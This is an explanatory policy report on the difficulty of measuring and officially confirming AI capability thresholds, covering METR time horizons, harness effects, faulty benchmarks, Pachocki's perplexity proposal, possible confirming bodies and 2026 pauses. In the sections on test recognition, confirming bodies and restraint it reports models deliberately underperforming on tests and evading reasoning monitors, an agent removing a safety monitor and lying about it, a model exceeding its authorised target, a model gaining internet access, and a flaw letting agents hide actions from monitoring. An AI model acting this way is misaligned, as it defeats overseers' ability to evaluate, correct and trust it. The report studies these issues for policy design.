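METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their tests include far longer tasks than earlier tests did. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

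A working week is about 40 hours, so if the report is right, Astra has crossed the hypothetical law's threshold. But OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about eleven weeks before these readings were published. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 1.6-fold in eleven weeks. The law would have taken effect on the basis of a model that was no longer the best available, and OpenAI would have had that model since before its release.

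In the same update, METR also tested judgement, with less impressive results. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

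AI can complete much longer tasks in tests than in ordinary work. Naam used data published by Google and OpenAI on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, AI completed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates from the Epoch index of METR's 80% horizon, which is based on test tasks, are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

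Some of this gap comes from whose time METR counts. Its times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. A 24-hour task could then take that expert less than three hours. Naam's ratio also depends on his adjustments, so the exact figure is shaky. But Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six models tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

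The 24-hour reading probably exaggerates how close AI is to replacing researchers, so a law that relied on it could be triggered too early. The reading is less misleading for hacking, because an attacker can often check automatically whether an attempt worked.

### Harnesses and faulty tests

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a number of attempts. On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with.

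The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, so a law with a cut-off of 90% would have taken effect only with the second. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, which is sensible because every model then gets the same help. A law meant to prevent harm has more reason to use 99.9%, since a developer or someone who stole the model would use the best harness available. Someone might also write a better harness a year after the model's release, and the model would then cross the threshold without further training.

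Harness effects are sometimes smaller. When METR moved to new testing software in January, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes on the same tasks, while the horizon for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. METR attributed only a small share of the overall change in its readings to the software.

The tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that companies long used to compare models. OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. If the tests for those 82 problems rejected everything a perfect programmer wrote, that programmer would score only 83.6%, while a weaker model that had memorised the expected answers could score higher. A law with a 90% cut-off might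 then miss the more capable system and catch the less capable one. OpenAI has since also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

Mathematics benchmarks can also contain errors, even though proofs and numerical answers seem easy to check. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Epoch was right to make the corrections, but scores from before and after them are not directly comparable.

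### Pachocki's proposal to measure perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which would make the industry less dependent on tests like these. Perplexity applies to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text and code. He argues that later stages of training mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created. Benchmarks become less informative as models improve, but he expects perplexity, which OpenAI has tracked for years, to stay informative.

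To calculate it, a developer gives the model held-out text. The model reads one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The log-perplexity is about 0.77 and the perplexity is about 2.15. Roughly speaking, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

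OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a value of 0.8 means a perplexity of *e*^0.8, or about 2.23. In base 2, 0.8 would mean a perplexity of about 1.74, so a statute would have to name the base. The table uses natural logarithms and the levels that Free Press Journal reports from Pachocki's post.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI associates with this level |
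|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities, which OpenAI cannot yet name |

Pachocki cites mathematics as an example of how quickly things can change. OpenAI had given its models open problems for over a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began getting answers one after another. He thinks research on AI itself could speed up in the same way, with many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. He doubts that monitoring will improve fast enough to keep up.

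That is why Pachocki wants developers to accept common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. To pass the first limit, developers might need a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow, but Pachocki set no date for the first, according to PYMNTS. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to the plan.

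A developer can measure perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before teaching the model to use tools or turning it into a product. The proposed legal threshold would therefore give some lead time that a test of the finished system would not.

### What perplexity leaves out

Perplexity misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, and Pachocki himself listed several other weaknesses. Developers use different test and training data, so their perplexity figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also does not correspond to any task that people care about.

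He also doesn't know how low log-perplexity can go. Some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle, so the floor is above zero. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 would eliminate half of the error above the floor if the floor on OpenAI's data is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. Without knowing the floor, nobody can tell whether a limit of 0.7 would be a modest improvement on today's models or a very large one.

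Outside critics have focused on whether the figures can be compared between models. Zvi Mowshowitz supports publishing them but notes that models split text into tokens differently (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Log-perplexity is the average error per token, so it depends on the number of tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 80, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while the one that splits it into 80 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but it would not correct for differences in data.

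Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code. The code is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. If OpenAI released it, developers could train on it and lower their scores without making their models any more capable. Even if the code stays private, a developer could train less on code and more on biology. Its model would then stay above a limit measured on code while becoming more dangerous in a different field. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

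The strongest evidence against relying on perplexity comes from OpenAI's own chart, which shows that it changed little between GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's best models rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, or 90-fold. Most of that progress came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. Almost none of it would have counted under a law that relied on perplexity. Pachocki wants other measurements used alongside perplexity, but in a period like that one the law would have to rely mainly on those, which would bring back the difficulties with benchmarks.

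Perplexity also cannot be used to predict which ability will appear at which level. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that the abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity would appear where they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted it. The figure of 0.68 to 0.7 is therefore a guess that something will happen, and OpenAI concedes that the company may not be testing for the right thing. A legislature could justify a limit there as a point to pause and investigate, but not as the level at which a known danger begins.

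Perplexity still has some use. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric to track and to build limits around. It is most informative for comparing models in one company's series, measured on the same data split into the same tokens. A sudden fall in perplexity within that series would be a good reason to test the next model more thoroughly before using it.

### When a model recognises the test

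All the tests of finished models assume that the model does its best, or at least behaves as it would in real use. That assumption is getting weaker because models increasingly recognise tests. Pachocki expects them to become more aware of when people are evaluating or training them, and existing methods of auditing their behaviour to work less well.

The possibility that a model is deliberately underperforming casts much more doubt on a negative test result than on a positive one. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network, it has the ability to do so, provided that it did not cheat and had not seen the answers in its training data. If it fails, it may lack the ability or it may have deliberately underperformed.

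Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present, and never when it is absent. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 9%. But if the model recognises half of these tests and deliberately fails them, the test detects the ability only 45% of the time, and the chance after a failure is still about 35%.

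Whether a model can recognise a test could decide whether a law takes effect. Suppose officials should act when the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is above 10%. If the model fails a test it cannot recognise, the result would justify leaving the developer alone, but if it can often recognise tests, it may have failed deliberately, and the same result would justify stopping the developer. Evaluators rarely know how often a model recognises tests, so they cannot say which response is justified.

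Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. This was a different kind of misbehaviour, so it doesn't prove the test wrong, but it is a good reason not to assume that a 0% test result will hold in real use.

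Evaluators can make tests more realistic, or look for signs inside the model that it has recognised a test. They can also train the model on the task, which makes it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose. These methods reduce the risk of underestimating the model's capability but don't remove it.

### What measurement can support now

Evaluators can rank models fairly well. When METR revised its tasks in January, it listed old and new scores for seven models. Some scores changed by more than half, but the order stayed the same. A rule that applied to the most capable models would therefore rest on more reliable measurements than one with a fixed cut-off score. Models with similar scores are harder to rank, since the uncertainty intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlapped a good deal.

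Tests can also put a lower bound on some abilities. METR's evidence that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 8.5 hours is much better than its evidence about whether the model could handle 24-hour tasks. Upper bounds are weaker because the tests have too few tasks hard enough to find a model's limit, and models may perform below their full ability.

Measurements usually cannot show when a threshold was crossed. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range that represents more than a year of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. Changes in the speed of research take even longer to confirm. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's data from inside Anthropic shows progress getting steeper around October 2025. METR did not report this until November 2026, and it needed results from unreleased models to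 do so. With only the public models, thezvi notes, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

The invented law could have taken effect at very different times in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, would have triggered it if the law used the top of METR's interval. GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered it in June if the law used the main estimate and did not count cheating as failure. If cheating did count as failure, the law might not have taken effect until the November reading of GPT-6 Astra. Drafters can reduce this uncertainty by specifying in the law the scoring rule, the harness, and whether to use the main estimate or a bound. A law that only required better security could reasonably use the top of the interval, because a false alarm would do little harm. A law that halted an industry would need a reading whose whole interval lay above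 24 hours, and METR might not be able to provide one until well after the model had crossed the threshold.

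## Who could confirm that a threshold has been crossed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day, places the model below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Astra had also just scored up to 99.9% on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The foundation called the result a milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI" (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

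These statements can all be true, because they are about different things. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its puzzles have fixed rules and closed goals that the real world lacks. OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps the company's own researchers. Astra scored 78% on 41 real bugs that had taken those researchers hours or days to fix, below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Brockman was giving a hedged personal opinion. He said it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*) and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

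If an emergency law had been set to take effect at AGI, an official could have cited Brockman to invoke it or ARC Prize to justify not invoking it. No law gave either of them the authority to decide whether AGI had arrived. Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed Astra and had not asked for any changes, but The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that the release did not need government approval. The review was voluntary, and the executive order behind it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

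OpenAI's own classification probably had the most legal weight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had known that Astra was above a threshold and published the opposite, the state could have sought a penalty. But the law does not require rival companies or other governments to accept OpenAI's classification, even if it is honest.

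A finding made on launch day would also have used some wrong numbers. OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health test it had set up wrongly.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, its main investor. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the companies tried to define when AGI would count as achieved.

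OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's non-profit board was to decide when such a system existed. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages. An AI system that outperformed people at 60% of tasks could meet the definition if it refers to tasks but not if it refers to wages, because those tasks might account for only 40% of wages.

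The next test was financial, according to a December 2024 report in The Information. Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can count profits, but profits are a poor indicator of general intelligence, since a fairly ordinary chatbot with a billion subscribers might pass the test while a much more capable model with few customers failed it. Because the test referred to the *ability* to generate profits, someone would also have had to forecast sales.

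In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service and its share of OpenAI's revenue would also last until AGI.

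The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process were unchanged, but they replaced the arrangement two months later. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, its licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The panel apparently never received a declaration to verify.

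OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding of AGI, which would have let it keep more of its revenue and sell through other cloud companies, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. For example, if OpenAI had owed Microsoft a fifth of $50 billion in yearly revenue, each year without a finding would have been worth $10 billion to Microsoft. One advantage of this conflict was that OpenAI had a reason to look for evidence of AGI, Microsoft had a reason to look for flaws in that evidence, and both could afford good experts.

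An emergency law would reverse OpenAI's incentive, because a finding that the threshold had been crossed would stop its work. The October 2025 procedure would then fail, since the panel could only verify what OpenAI declared, and OpenAI would have a strong incentive to declare nothing. A legislature copying the panel would have to let it open an inquiry itself or let someone else request one. The reversal is also a reason to discount Brockman's September statement. The clause had been gone for four months by then, and calling Astra AGI neither harmed nor benefited OpenAI under the contract.

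Aguilera Briones proposes that anyone assessing a definition of AGI should ask who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may revise it. As a model for a public law, the Microsoft–OpenAI clause does badly on nearly all of these questions, and the panel was its only improvement. Two companies with a stake in the verdict wrote the definition, did not publish the 2023 version, and could change it whenever both agreed.

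Both companies eventually accepted calendar dates in place of a capability threshold. This is some evidence that well-advised parties with a lot of money at stake found the threshold unworkable, although they had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds, and Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The earlier deadline of 2030 is still worth copying because it limited how long a dispute about AGI could matter.

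### How other bodies confirm an emergency

Institutions in public health, famine relief and economics already make official findings about events that have blurred edges.

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern. Its rules define this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The process works roughly as follows:

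1. A government assesses an outbreak with four questions: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade.
2. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours.
3. The WHO's director-general convenes an emergency committee of outside experts, who advise on whether the event meets the definition.
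4. The director-general decides. He can go against the committee, as he did over mpox in July 2022, when nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one.

This process has no numerical cut-off, and the committee can hesitate. It met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was almost evenly divided. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because they had no intermediate option. The director-general declared an emergency a week later, on 30 January. In that week, the number of confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818, though some of the increase came from more testing. An independent review later concluded that he could have declared the emergency at the first meeting.

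The committee asked for an intermediate level of alert. Governments have since added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", but no lower one. An AI panel with only two options would probably hesitate in the same way, particularly if a finding would halt an industry. It would be more willing to act early if it could first issue a warning that required developers to hand over data.

Nearly every government has a duty to report disease outbreaks to the WHO, and no comparable duty exists for AI. Governments sometimes report late or hide an outbreak, but doctors, travellers and foreign laboratories can detect one without their help. Outsiders would have no similar way to detect that a company's unreleased model had begun to do most of the company's research.

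Famine has the settled indicators that AI lacks. UN agencies, governments and charities share a system called the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which normally classifies an area as in famine when it passes three cut-offs:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

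In an area with 500,000 people, the death-rate threshold for famine is 100 deaths a day. Local analysts make the assessment, and the Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent specialists, checks it before anyone announces a famine.

Data are often missing, because famines tend to happen where war keeps survey teams out. The system therefore allows a finding of famine "with reasonable evidence". Analysts need clear evidence that an area has passed two of the cut-offs, and must judge from the rest of the evidence that it has probably passed the third. The committee used this category for Gaza Governorate in August 2025, when the system for recording deaths had largely broken down. In June 2024 it had declined to endorse an outside analysis that found famine in northern Gaza, because the evidence was too uncertain.

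An AI law could borrow this rule. Suppose it named three kinds of evidence that AI had automated most research at a company: the company's internal records, outside tests of its models, and an unexplained fall in the time between model generations. If the company withheld its records, the confirming body could still make a finding from the other two, so developers would gain less from hiding data than they do now.

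The famine cut-offs measure suffering that has already begun, which is a serious drawback. By the time the UN declared a famine in Somalia in July 2011, perhaps half of the roughly 258,000 people who died in that crisis were already dead. Analysts can also project a famine before it starts, but donors tend to respond more strongly to a confirmed one. Clear numbers also do not guarantee agreement. Sudan's government suspended its cooperation with the system in December 2024, and Israel rejected the finding on Gaza.

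In the United States, a committee of academic economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private non-profit, decides when each recession began and ended. It looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, and it weighs employment, income, spending and industrial output without a fixed formula. The committee has plenty of time to decide, and few people dispute its dates. But it didn't announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007, and it announced the start of the 2020 recession in June of that year, about two months after it had ended.

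The committee can wait because governments can act without its permission. An AI panel could not wait, because at the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November, the length of task that AI can finish would grow roughly tenfold in 12 months.

Economists have tried to get around the delay with a separate, faster signal. In 2019, Claudia Sahm proposed that the government send payments to households once the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule would have triggered payments early in past recessions, but it would also have triggered them in the summer of 2024, while the economy kept growing. That false alarm would have cost some money and done little other harm. A similar signal could reasonably start an AI inquiry, while the slower committee would decide only on a halt.

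People trust the recession committee partly because its members have no stake in the answer and partly because it works from public statistics that government agencies collect. There are no equivalent public statistics on AI, since AI companies hold the most useful figures and decide what to release.

### The candidates for AI

Each body that could confirm that an AI threshold has been crossed lacks something that the famine or health system has. The table describes each body as of December 2026.

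| | Access | Legal power | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU scientific panel** | Through the European Commission, which can demand documents, model access and source code | Can alert the Commission, which can restrict or recall a model | Members must be independent of AI developers | Untested; several steps follow an alert |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Whatever developers agree to | None over developers | Part of a government that also wants AI investment | Days or weeks before a release |
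| **CAISI and other US agencies** | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before a broad release | None to block a release | Answer to the president | Fast, if developers cooperate |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Like an employee's | None, unless a law adds it | Outside organisations, but the company grants the access | Potentially continuous |
| **White House Accord auditor** | Whatever the company provides | None; the accord is voluntary | Weak if the company chooses and pays the auditor | Probably periodic |
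| **International panel** | None of its own so far | None so far | Potentially the best, if no country controls it | Probably slow |

The EU's expert panel is the closest thing in law to a confirming body. Under the AI Act, up to 60 independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then ask the developer for documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

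An alert needs only a reasoned suspicion, which is a sensible standard for opening an inquiry but much too weak for an emergency. The Commission's powers to evaluate models began only on 2 August 2026, so little is known about how fast it would act. The Next Web notes that these powers apply once a model is on the market. That is probably too late to catch self-improvement, because a company could use a model in its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it.

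The British institute has more experience of testing frontier models but depends on what developers give it. It examined whether people could still monitor Astra, and OpenAI published a summary in the system card. The institute found that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing out its reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that the 31-minute figure might be too high if Astra had seen similar problems in training. It ran out of time for its tests of Astra as an agent, and up to 80% of the reasoning summaries it wanted were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. It therefore made no claim about whether Astra could be monitored overall, which would have given a minister little help in deciding whether to stop the release.

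In the United States, CAISI has the technical role, but the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered" under Trump's June order. Brockman declined to tell reporters how the government had tested Astra, saying he did not want to misstate the nuances of the process. Forlini reports that the details of the voluntary framework are not public. A secret process can protect information about hacking, but a foreign government would have little reason to accept its result.

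Evaluators embedded in a company would get the best evidence. Amodei wants them to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. An evaluator who attended research meetings might notice that people had stopped choosing the experiments, which no test of a finished model would show. Anthropic has committed to admitting such evaluators, and Amodei asks governments to require the same of every frontier company. Until governments require it, the company can end the arrangement, so an evaluator who wants to stay has a reason to avoid an unwelcome finding.

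Even evaluators inside the company, with full access to a model, would struggle to confirm that it was below a threshold, because the model might underperform on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

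The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said the firms would "self-police" AI development, the Associated Press reported. Auditors are good at checking whether a company followed its own procedures. An auditor could confirm, for example, that OpenAI ran every test its framework requires before it rated Astra below High for self-improvement. Judging whether those were the right tests takes different expertise, and the accord would not oblige any government to act on the answer.

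An international panel would have the best chance of persuading rival countries. The UN created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its job is to summarise published evidence each year, and it cannot inspect laboratories. MacAskill proposes an expert panel that would decide when an intelligence explosion had begun. Its decision would be final only because the United States had promised to accept it, and no government has made such a promise.

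Countries without a frontier company have the most to gain from an international body. Aguilera Briones argues that governments that import AI also import other people's definitions of it, and need to be able to contest and revise those definitions. Kenya or Brazil could not easily check a finding by the National Security Agency, but either could nominate an expert to an international panel and read any dissent that expert wrote.

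### Keeping the developers' knowledge without giving them the vote

Keeping developers out of the decision can prevent conflicts of interest, but it can also make a finding less accurate, because developers know things about their models that outsiders do not.

For example, the outside and internal tests behind Astra's Critical rating for hacking gave different results. Irregular, an outside security company, reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts gave the model more help, including up to 64 copies working together, and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after 12 more hours it broke into the official version. A panel that excluded OpenAI's evidence might well have decided that Astra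 was below the threshold.

In this case the developer's evidence counted against its own model, which makes the evidence more believable. The system card's statement that Astra was below High for self-improvement deserves more scrutiny, because OpenAI benefited from that result, designed and scored the tests, and set the levels.

A law could require developers to supply evidence and help run the tests, but have a panel with no stake in the result decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Panel members would need to give up shares in AI companies, and perhaps wait a year or two after leaving the panel before joining one. These rules would exclude some of the best candidates, because relatively few people understand frontier training well and many of them own stock in their employers.

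Capture can also happen without money. Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is banking, where some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks. Evaluators who spend two years among friendly, impressive researchers could easily come to share their assumptions. It would help to rotate evaluators regularly and to give the final decision to colleagues who had never been embedded with those researchers.

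Who chooses the evaluators matters at least as much as the rules the evaluators follow. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks. He endorsed a California bill to designate qualified independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and another to set independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. He would prefer a federal system, with uniform standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. If a public agency assigned evaluators from a list of designated organisations and paid them from an industry levy, a company could not choose a lenient one.

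Secrecy is harder to deal with, because some of it is justified. A report that explained exactly how a model broke into a browser would help criminals, and one that explained why research had sped up would help competitors. But rivals who cannot see the evidence will suspect that the finding serves someone's interests. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the conclusion, the vote, any dissent and the kind of evidence used, and to show the rest to a few cleared experts from other companies and countries. Those experts could say publicly whether they agreed without giving their reasons.

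Another safeguard is to require two bodies to agree. Suppose each detects a real crossing 80% of the time, raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and errs independently of the other.

| | Real crossings detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **One body decides** | 80% | 10% |
| **Both must agree** | 64% | 1% |
| **Either is enough** | 96% | 19% |

A law could let either body trigger a demand for data but require both to agree before the government halted development. Having two bodies helps less if they rely on the same evidence. If both used figures from the company's own system card, a mistake in those figures would probably mislead both.

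### When nobody decides in time

A confirming body may also fail to reach a finding, as the British institute did on Astra's overall monitorability. A law has to specify what happens then. If the developer may proceed once the deadline passes without a finding, it benefits from sending documents late and answering questions slowly. If the developer must wait, it has a strong reason to cooperate, but an agency that is short of staff or hostile to the company can block any model by doing nothing.

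The law could instead restrict only the uses that the missing tests cover. The institute had not finished testing Astra as an agent. Under such a law, OpenAI might have had to keep Astra from working unattended until those tests were done, but people could still have asked it questions in a chat window. The institute would have to say which tests it still needed and how long they would take, and a court could intervene if the institute kept asking for more time.

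## Whether a confirmed threshold would produce the right action

Even if everyone accepted a finding that AI had crossed a threshold, it would do no good unless it led to a measure that suited the danger. Governments and AI companies held back advanced models several times in 2026, which is the best evidence of what leads to restraint in practice.

### What set off restraint in 2026

| Date | What stopped or slowed | Stated cause | Type of cause |
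|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide | A US export control order, after a report that users could bypass Fable's safeguards | Government order |
| Late June | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a few approved customers | A US government request over security | Government request |
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at its Critical level for hacking | Capability finding |
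| Announced 18 August | OpenAI paused some later-stage training for two weeks | The July attack on Hugging Face | Incident |
| September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Finding about behaviour |
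| 30 November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | A wish to meet a higher safety standard | Choice made in advance |

Only one of these seven measures, or about 14%, followed a finding about a capability threshold. That was the August pause on Astra work, which Reuters reported at the time. (Axios reported the two-week training pause.)

The share depends on what one counts. After OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in September, it limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, which could count as an eighth measure. US officials presumably also had GPT-5.6's abilities in mind when they asked OpenAI to hold it back. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the officials wanted to approve access customer by customer because of security concerns, though they announced no threshold.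 Counting both cases would raise the share to three in eight.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI might have released an equally capable model that stayed within its instructions. A law based only on capability would therefore not have addressed the problem that stopped the release.

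The September pause shows how a company ends a restriction it has imposed on itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this three weeks later, on 23 October. Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

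Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of restraint without outside pressure. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but the delay evidently did not drive the share price down.

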